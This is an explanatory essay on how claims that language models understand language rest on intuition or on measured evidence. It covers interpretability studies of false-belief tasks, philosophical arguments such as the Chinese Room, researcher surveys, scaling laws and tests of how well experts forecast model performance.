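# Intuition and measured evidence in claims about what language models understand

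## What is known about a language model and what has to be inferred

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. People disagree about whether a model understands the text it processes and produces, and both sides are confident. Some have run tests, while others argue from how a model is built or how a conversation with one went. To weigh these answers, a reader needs to know which facts about a model are known and which have to be inferred.

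### How a model is made and run

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, short strings of characters that often don't match the meaningful parts of a word. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model replaces each number with a vector (a long list of numbers learned in training) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into every vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in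 its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few hundred tokens takes a few hundred runs.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Before training they are random, and so are the predictions. At each position in the training text, an algorithm computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when it is one hundredth. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, the main phase of training covered roughly 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026).

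Further training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists three steps used for a smaller sibling, OLMo 2 1B: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers; direct preference optimization, which moves it towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers of reasoning models also train them to write out intermediate steps before answering. All of this training adjusts the weights by the same kind of small shifts, without anyone writing in rules about subjects such as cupboards or beliefs.

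Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. Each of OLMo-2-7B's 32 layers outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, which makes 131,072 numbers per token and about 13 million for a 100-token story. Anyone who has the weights can record all of these, along with the many more computed inside the layers.

### Looking inside, and understanding what is there

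Training does not label a model's weights or activations. The training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and a weight with no nameable purpose can reduce that penalty just as well as a weight with one. A developer can therefore trace exactly how an activation in layer 12 was computed without knowing what it is for.

The usual metaphor for this situation, the black box, blurs two separate claims. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) explains it as a thing whose components "can't be observed or easily understood", but being impossible to observe is importantly different from being hard to understand.

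The claim that "we cannot look inside" a language model is true only for outsiders, and only when the company keeps the weights to itself. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers with access can read every artificial neuron separately, while a brain scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each small volume. Even with published weights, outsiders may know too little about the training data to check whether it included a given test question. They can read the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, but *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that its developer has not disclosed how much text it trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 selected model entries from 17 families, classed 27 of them as open in this limited sense. The other 14 came with substantial access to training code and data, or with enough information for outsiders to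 attempt a reproduction.

Someone can have full access to a neural network and still not understand how it works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) gives the example of a network that recognises objects. The network is defined in under 100 lines of code that students can follow. After training, its makers have every weight and every elementary operation, in that sense "a complete description", but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

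In 2023 a team had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what activates each neuron in the older model GPT-2. The descriptions matched the actual behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well (a correlation of at least 0.8) but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Newer methods look for patterns across many neurons and trace how one pattern influences the next. Keller and Eisenmann, writing in July 2026, still judge that the resulting explanations cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. They also observe that a developer knows a model's architecture, training data and objective but cannot predict from these what the model will be able to do. Anyone who wants to know has to test the model or rely on judgement.

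### Intuition and measured evidence

Taking a view, without a stated and repeatable test behind it, is what "intuition" means here. It may come from decades of research or from an evening of chatting. Measured evidence is the result of a procedure that somebody has written down well enough for others to repeat, and that could have come out the other way. (An opinion survey meets this standard too, but what it measures is the people who answer it.)

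Intuitions can be correct, and a careful test can measure the wrong thing. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested models on nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks when Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. A model with 3 billion weights got 94% right on items that mentioned only one colour, which it could answer by copying that colour. It got 28% on items that mentioned both colours, where guessing between the two would have given 50%. Taken alone, the 94% figure would have been accurate and repeatable but misleading. A sceptic relying only on intuition would have been closer to the truth. The one-colour version lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures.

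### Three levels of evidence: Maxi's chocolate

Since 1983, psychologists have used false-belief stories to find out when children grasp that other people can be wrong. In one story, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to the green one while he is away. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The answer is the blue cupboard, and reaching it by reasoning requires keeping Maxi's belief separate from the facts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use this story to distinguish three levels at which one can gather evidence about a language model.

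**Behavioural evidence** comes from testing a model from outside. The tester supplies the story, asks the question and scores the reply. This works on any model, including closed ones, and allows a comparison with children. A reply of "blue" shows that the model gets this story right, but not how. The story is famous, so the model may have seen it in training, along with the answer. A crude habit, such as naming the first cupboard mentioned, would also produce "blue".

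Varying the task narrows the possible explanations for a model's answer. If the cupboards have transparent doors, Maxi can see the chocolate when he returns, and the right answer changes to green. Another variation is to change the order of events. In a related task by Steele and colleagues, two characters paint a cup in turn and an onlooker sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B named the colour the onlooker would believe in 87% of cases, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter came last, because it was partly repeating the most recent colour. Three models with 7 billion weights solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

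*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier work and reports that models commonly show some sensitivity to what characters believe, but that they perform worse than people and that small changes to the story make their answers less accurate. Researchers also disagree over whether a test made for children measures the same thing in a model. Much of the earlier work used models that are now old. Even if a model passed every variation of the test, that would show only that it has some reliable way of reaching the answer.

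**Representational evidence** shows that a piece of information can be read from a model's activations. For Maxi, researchers would train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations where he thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it actually is. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either while she watches or without her seeing. Probes could read what was actually true from many of the model's attention heads. For the character's belief, probes did no better than chance on most heads but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers.

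When asked directly and given two options, the same model answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. So the model contained information about the character's belief that its answers mostly didn't reflect. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information the researcher can read. Van Duijn and colleagues also caution that a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself from simpler information in the activations.

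**Causal evidence** shows that changing an internal state changes the output in the predicted way. If researchers shift the encoded belief from blue to green without changing the story, and the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, that state very likely helps produce the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues call this level "mechanistic", but they define it by whether the model causally uses the information, so "causal" is more exact.

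Zhu and colleagues also carried out such interventions. When they pushed the activations in a direction that their probes associated with a character believing something untrue, accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%. Accuracy on stories where the character's belief was true fell from 95% to 85%, partly because the model gave more unusable replies. A push in a random direction left false-belief accuracy at 33%. A push along the direction that the probes had found for the character's belief on its own hardly changed it (30%), even though the researchers could read the belief along that direction.

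*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to explain what researchers can claim after a successful intervention. If an edit to some layer makes the model refuse, a researcher may claim that editing there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The researcher may not yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. In Maxi's case, researchers still wouldn't know after a successful edit how the model got from the story to the belief, or whether other parts of the model could do the same job.

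Changing a model's answer by editing its internal state can leave some doubt about whether that state concerns belief at all. Steele and colleagues copied a small slice of activations from a run about a character who believes a cup is red into a run about one who believes it is blue, and the model's answer about the character's belief changed to red. The same slice also controlled the model's answer about the cup's real colour, with 89–95% of the effect carrying over. The slice held a colour without marking it as believed or real, so the changed answer doesn't show that the slice represented the character's belief.

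### What a mechanistic explanation adds

A mechanistic explanation identifies which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they combine. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) sought to explain in this way how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks the beliefs of characters in a story. They argued that earlier decoding and steering work, including that of Zhu and colleagues, had not shown how models solve such tasks. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds.

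In their account, the model marks each character and object by order of mention, first or second, in layers 20–34. By layers 33–38, those markers are stored together at the word for the matching drink, along with a marker for the drink itself. When the question names a character and a container, the model matches their markers against the stored ones to retrieve the drink's marker. Through layers 34–52, the final token carries only this marker, something like "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to retrieve the word "coffee" from the story.

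An account this specific supports predictions that a causal effect alone does not. In one story, beer is mentioned first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". In another, tea is mentioned first and is the right answer. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second run into the first. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, as one would expect if the activations already encoded the word. When they copied from layers 34–52, the answer became "beer", which was the right answer to neither question. This is hard to explain unless the copied activations encoded "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was given. This account could also help someone guess where the model might fail, such as in stories where the order of mention is unclear.

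Each experiment used 80 short, uniform stories, all of which the model already answered correctly, and there are further results on two other models. For the part closest to Maxi's situation, where it matters who saw what, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what one of the retrieved pieces of information encodes.

A year later, Steele and colleagues studied other models with simpler sentences and divided the computation differently. In their account, one place holds the value, and a switch at the point of the question selects whether belief or reality gets read out. They think the switch may correspond to one side of the lookback, but they intervened at a different point in the computation and say that equating the two would require a further test. They also warn that a slice of activations can pass a swapping test because the search for it was flexible, even if it isn't the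 model's own mechanism. In such a case the mechanism is not identifiable, meaning that the available observations fit more than one explanation.

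## What claims about understanding rest on

People who say that a language model does or doesn't understand may cite test scores or experiments on the model's activations. Some argue from what understanding is, or from how developers train a model. Others recall a startling conversation or a silly mistake, or draw on years of building such systems. One way to find out what a claim rests on is to ask which result would lead the speaker to give it up. If no result could, the claim may still be true, but more testing won't settle it.

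### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a program written out as instructions. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese sentences. Searle knows no Chinese and sees only shapes, but by following the instructions he passes back suitable replies in Chinese. Van Gulick (1998), in *Chinese room argument*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Searle seems to be running the program yet understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

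A common reply is that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all the instructions, so that the system contained nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he added that his stomach could also be described as processing information, and that it was ridiculous to think a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person alone did not. That last claim appeals to intuition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for thought experiments that lead people to a conclusion in this way, and he counted the Chinese Room among them. Someone who pictures a man shuffling paper easily forgets how much memory and knowledge of the world a program would need to converse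 well.

Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's replies are fluent, so no test of behaviour can count against his argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. The argument targets functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Findings from a model's activations would also give someone who agrees with Searle little reason to change their mind, since these findings only describe the program in more detail. The disagreement depends on whether functionalism is true, and experiments on language models provide little evidence about that.

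### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a narrower argument, about language models in particular. It claims that a system trained only on form (strings of symbols) has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Its best-known illustration is an octopus that learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land. In the version retold in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), the octopus has to work out which object is a coconut. Knowing which words tend to occur near "coconut" doesn't help, because the octopus has never encountered what those words stand for either.

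"A priori" means independent of observation, so Bender and Koller did not offer their conclusion as a prediction to test, though their coconut example comes close to one. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2021 in which a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space, roughly which colours are close to each other. In another study from that year, language models needed only a few examples connecting words to the world to work out how other words connect to it. The octopus would still need somebody to show it a few objects, so Bender and Koller's conclusion could still hold for a system that gets no such help. But the gap between form and meaning may be much smaller than their story suggests.

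The argument also covers only systems trained on form alone. Developers now train many models on images too, and they train chatbots further on people's judgements of their replies. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes Mollo and Millière's proposal that this further training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, which next-word prediction alone might not do.

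### Two replies about meaning

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine" even though it refers to nothing that could exist. The stamps a person has seen don't fix the meaning of "postage stamp" either. A country could make stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones, but these would still be stamps if one paid for them and attached them to letters to get them delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Text can teach these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. The octopus would lack part of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance,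 just as people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition lacked part of that concept.

If this is right, researchers can investigate whether a model grasps meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say the answer depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, which nobody can infer from its architecture, training data or objective. Their case would be weaker if those relations turned out to be very unlike human ones. They think studies already show that models grasp meanings to some extent, but some of the support they cite is success at tasks such as answering factual questions, which is only indirect evidence by their own standard.

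Millière and Buckner raise several problems for this reply. If meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, changing one part could alter every meaning in it. Ned Block, who developed the theory, also counted a concept's links to perception and action as part of its role, and language models have no straightforward equivalent of these links. It is also unclear whether correlations learned from text amount to the inferential roles the theory requires or only imitate them. Intervening on a model's activations could show that the model uses the relation between "stamp" and "letter" to reach an answer. But the theory also requires that some inferences be correct and others mistaken, and an intervention can't establish that.

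In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that words need a connection to the world, but argue that a speaker can get it from other people. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the pattern would mean nothing. But suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads that sentence in a one-sentence article and sends it in a text message. He has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, but the name still refers to Peano because Luke learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same article would have the same connection, provided it counts as part of that community.

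Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the obvious reasons for denying that a language model's words refer to anything are weak, but they don't claim to have shown that the words do refer. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. Critics point out that on Saul Kripke's original account, a speaker has to intend to use a name for the same person as whoever they learned it from, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report one answer, from Pepp (2025), that mechanically repeating a name is enough to pass on its reference.

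This dispute concerns the history of words and who counts as a speaker, so a benchmark score would not settle it. For the same reason, we would learn little about what a model knows if Mandelkern and Linzen turned out to be right. Luke can refer to Peano even though he can't tell him from Gödel, and a model's words could likewise refer to things about which the model gets almost everything wrong.

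### "It only predicts the next word"

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together pieces of language according to how those pieces usually combine, without any reference to meaning. In everyday arguments, people often turn this into the claim that a model "only predicts the next word" and therefore can't reason or understand.

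Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It leaves out the later stages of training, which optimise a model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. In the 2026 preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why rivers carve the landscapes they do. Kelly makes this criticism without arguing that models think. He holds that they reproduce the form of pointing to evidence without the actual link to it, and that better prediction alone won't restore that link.

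Taken literally, the parrot claim is testable, and it fails. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that doesn't occur in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. A more careful sceptic says that models do well on tasks similar enough to their training examples but can't be relied on elsewhere. Evidence supports this version, since small changes to a task's wording or structure can make performance collapse. Reliable success on tasks demonstrably unlike anything in the training data would count against it.

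Researchers can run such tests by training small models on restricted data. In work from 2022, standard models recombined known words in familiar sentence structures almost perfectly but failed almost completely at new structures. Other researchers later traced much of this failure to quirks in how the benchmark's answers were written, and the models improved significantly when the researchers removed these quirks without changing the meaning. The original result therefore supports the sceptic less strongly than it first appeared to.

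### Conversations, maps and years of experience

In July 2025, the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* quoted two sceptics who argue on different grounds. The philosopher Cheryl Chen observed that when a person says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather and have felt rain on their skin. In her view, genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT isn't. Her argument is one of principle, so better answers from ChatGPT wouldn't meet her condition, though a system that moved around and sensed its surroundings might.

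Keyon Vafa, who studies how to evaluate AI models, looks at what they get right and wrong. He notes that a language model can work out how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, a question it has presumably never seen. This suggests that it has a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that it uses to produce answers. Vafa and his colleagues then trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its output had invented roads and diagonal paths across a grid of right angles. Vafa concludes that such models apply countless memorised rules without a stable picture behind them, and he is waiting for models that reliably show consistent world models. However, his team built the Manhattan model only for this purpose, so extending the result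 to general chatbots requires a further argument.

A single conversation is much weaker evidence than Vafa's map, because people readily credit a fluent machine with understanding. After dialogues with Google's LaMDA, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in 2021 that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) includes both statements.

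Agüera y Arcas and LeCun both had long experience with AI systems but came to opposite conclusions. LeCun and Browning word their claim so that no amount of further text could change their minds. Experience of building models can suggest what to test, but Mitchell and Krakauer note that even the people who build systems on this scale have limited intuitions about them. Researchers can separately measure how well such judgement predicts what models do.

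### Scores and findings from inside

People who base claims about understanding on test scores can usually say what would undermine those claims. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on a test that gave an argument and asked which of two statements was consistent with it. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing, which undermined its original score as evidence of understanding.

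More broadly, Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that for models of this size, any test might contain statistical patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. That could be true, but then no test score could establish such understanding. A sceptic who makes this argument should say what other evidence would be enough. Mitchell and Krakauer do call for new methods that reveal the mechanisms behind a system's answers.

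According to van Duijn and colleagues, Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that grounding is ultimately an empirical question, and that researchers should find out whether a model's representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Millière and Buckner give an example of evidence from inside a model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In 2022, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that this impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. If the erasure had made no difference, they would have had to drop the claim that the model was using that information.

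A finding like this could change the mind of someone who thinks understanding means having and using the right internal representations, but someone who shares Chen's view could accept every such finding and still say the model doesn't understand.

### Two surveys

In mid-2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops computer systems for handling language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined.

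The survey's published results cover only 327 of the 480 people who completed it, those who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. The percentages also leave out those who didn't take a side, so Mitchell and Krakauer are wrong to describe the result as 51% of 480 people. The 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. The near-even split may therefore partly reflect who answered.

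Agreement rose to 67% when the survey asked about models that also learn from images or other data, so many of the doubts concerned text-only training in particular. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure a model's understanding, so some respondents must have believed that a model could come to understand language from text but that no text-only test could measure that understanding.

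*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, run between November 2024 and January 2025, with complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent technology were more likely to agree, while about 86% of computational linguists disagreed. The survey can't show whether respondents' goals shaped their verdicts or the reverse. When asked which tests measure intelligence, 62% said that no adequate test exists, so their own verdicts probably didn't rest on test scores.

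The 2022 and 2025 surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 51% and 29% doesn't show that researchers have lost faith in language models. The 2022 survey asked what a text-only model could understand in principle, while the 2025 survey asked about the intelligence of systems that already existed. The same person could have answered yes in 2022 and no in 2025 without changing their mind. The respondents also came from a different mix of fields.

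Højer and colleagues make a different comparison, which points the other way. They also asked respondents to tick the abilities that current systems lack. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which they read as a change since the even split of 2022. But a respondent who leaves a box empty isn't necessarily saying that systems have the ability. 47% did not tick embodiment, the property of being situated in a physical environment, which ChatGPT surely lacks. Measuring a trend would require asking comparable groups the same question at different times.

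### Reading too much into a model, or too little

Anthropomorphism means reading human traits into something that isn't human. With chatbots, researchers often call this the Eliza effect, after a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966 that, though simple, gave people the impression that it understood them. Højer and colleagues point out that researchers are also susceptible, since they describe their work with words such as "reasoning" and "understanding".

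The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 against "wishful mnemonics". Naming a procedure UNDERSTAND makes it sound as if the program understands before anyone has shown that it does. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that the program understood. Benchmark names have the same problem. Calling a test "general language understanding" encourages people to take a high score as proof of understanding, even if a model could get that score by spotting the word "not".

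Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error, dismissing a capacity because a model doesn't achieve it in the human way. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who think a model's words do refer, find "crippling anthropocentric biases" in the standard theories of reference. One respondent to Højer and colleagues held that intelligence is by definition a spectrum centred on human intelligence. Anyone who accepts this definition will rate a system lower for being unlike a person, however well it performs. Mitchell and Krakauer, despite their doubts, ask whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlations "shortcuts" if they ever gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding.

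Tests designed for people can lead observers to overestimate or underestimate a model. An observer may assume that a model that passes has whatever ability the test reveals in a person, or that a model that fails lacks it. Millière and Buckner warn that something unrelated to the ability can also cause a failure. McDermott's advice about labels applies to sceptics too. Anyone who describes what a model does as "mere pattern matching" should be able to say what the model will fail to do as a result.

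## How well expert judgement predicts what models do

People who understand a system can usually predict what it will do. An engineer can give the load at which a bridge will fail, and others can check the figure. Researchers can test judgements about language models in the same way, by writing down predictions before the results are in and then scoring them, even if they disagree about what understanding is.

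### Predicting the loss

The best predictions so far concern the training loss, which is the penalty −log *p* averaged over a large amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* weights, and the third is that from training on only *D* tokens. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling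 the number of weights cuts the second term by about a fifth.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the second term is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.08, and the third is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.16. Adding the unrounded terms to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. For Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, the predicted loss is 1.99. The formula therefore predicts that the smaller model will be better, although the two need roughly the same amount of computation to train.

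Most developers at the time were favouring larger models over more training text. An earlier formula, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, implied that someone with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, and it predicted text better than the larger Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection. The comparison didn't isolate the effects of model size and amount of text, because Chinchilla also used a different training algorithm that lowers the loss by itself. The researchers had no other pair of models of that size to compare.

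The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the published version worse. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. The formula still predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, but the gap is about half what it was with the original constants.

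The correction matters more for planning. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per weight. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches both Chinchilla itself and the estimates from two other methods in the same paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio should be proportional to *C* to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where *C* is the amount of computation. A hundredfold increase in computation would raise the ratio by more than half under the original constants but lower it by about a tenth under the corrected ones.

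Even the loss is harder to predict for runs much larger than those used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in computation widens.

### Why the loss doesn't settle what a model can do

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could lower it by getting slightly better at predicting news articles without improving at subtraction. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some abilities improve steadily as models grow, others level off and some get worse, while the overall loss falls smoothly.

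Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If so, a developer might predict the next model's loss to within a few hundredths and still not know what it will be able to do.

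Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
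|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.80 would barely seem to improve on whole answers. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 would then lift its whole-answer score from 0.35 to 0.90. On a test with 100 questions, the model at 0.50 would most likely get none right, and researchers might record the ability as absent. They could have anticipated the later improvement by scoring individual tokens or by asking many thousands of questions.

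A score can therefore jump suddenly without a sudden change in the model. Some abilities may still develop suddenly, so researchers have to measure this task by task. Errors also aren't always independent, since a model that uses the wrong method for a multiplication may get several digits wrong at once. The jump from 0.35 to 0.90 is a real improvement for someone who needs the whole answer to be correct.

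A smooth curve helps a forecaster only if they pick the right measure before the jump. Even then, a small error in extrapolating the curve can cause a large error in the forecast. For ten-token answers, someone who predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 when the actual figure is 0.90 will expect 60% of whole answers to be correct instead of 35%.

### Predicting scores on tasks

Researchers have since tried to predict task performance directly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that in earlier work these predictions were much noisier and less reliable than predictions of the loss, but that under controlled conditions accuracy often follows a simple curve as computation increases. It also notes that training models on the tasks being tested can make their performance look more predictable.

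*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a recent method that uses a neural network, instead of a curve chosen in advance, to predict a model's later accuracy on a task from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on tasks and model families it had not been trained on. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a method that accounts for both training computation and the amount of context in the prompt. It predicted scores accurately for versions of Llama-2, which is now an old model.

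These methods work best when someone has already turned an ability into a scored task and has results from earlier or smaller models. They help much less with an ability nobody has thought to measure.

### Experts choosing between research ideas

Expert judgement might be most useful where there is no curve to extrapolate. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed researchers two ideas for achieving the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked them which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published experiments.

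Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language research, and gave them 45 pairs of ideas. The majority view of the five experts on each pair was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while tossing a coin would give 50%. Choosing the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts using the same 45 pairs, so the figure overstates their accuracy. Ideas that involved more complicated mathematics often misled the experts.

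With so few pairs, a score of 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35% and 63%, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. But they didn't agree with each other much. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

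A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, which could also search earlier papers, got 64.4% of the same pairs right, seven percentage points more than the experts' majority vote. On the full test of 1,585 pairs it got 77% right, while the same model without fine-tuning got about 52%. Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes, far more feedback than most researchers get in a career. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, with 8 billion weights.

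Experts may still be good at rejecting hopeless ideas, even if they cannot choose between two plausible ones. The test did not measure this, because all the ideas came from papers at major conferences, so somebody had already judged them worth trying and reviewers had judged the papers worth publishing. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair on average, and could not run a small experiment first.

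### Forecasting benchmark scores

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models would improve. In 2021, 73 of them predicted the best score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the model Chinchilla had scored 67.6%, higher than both forecasts.

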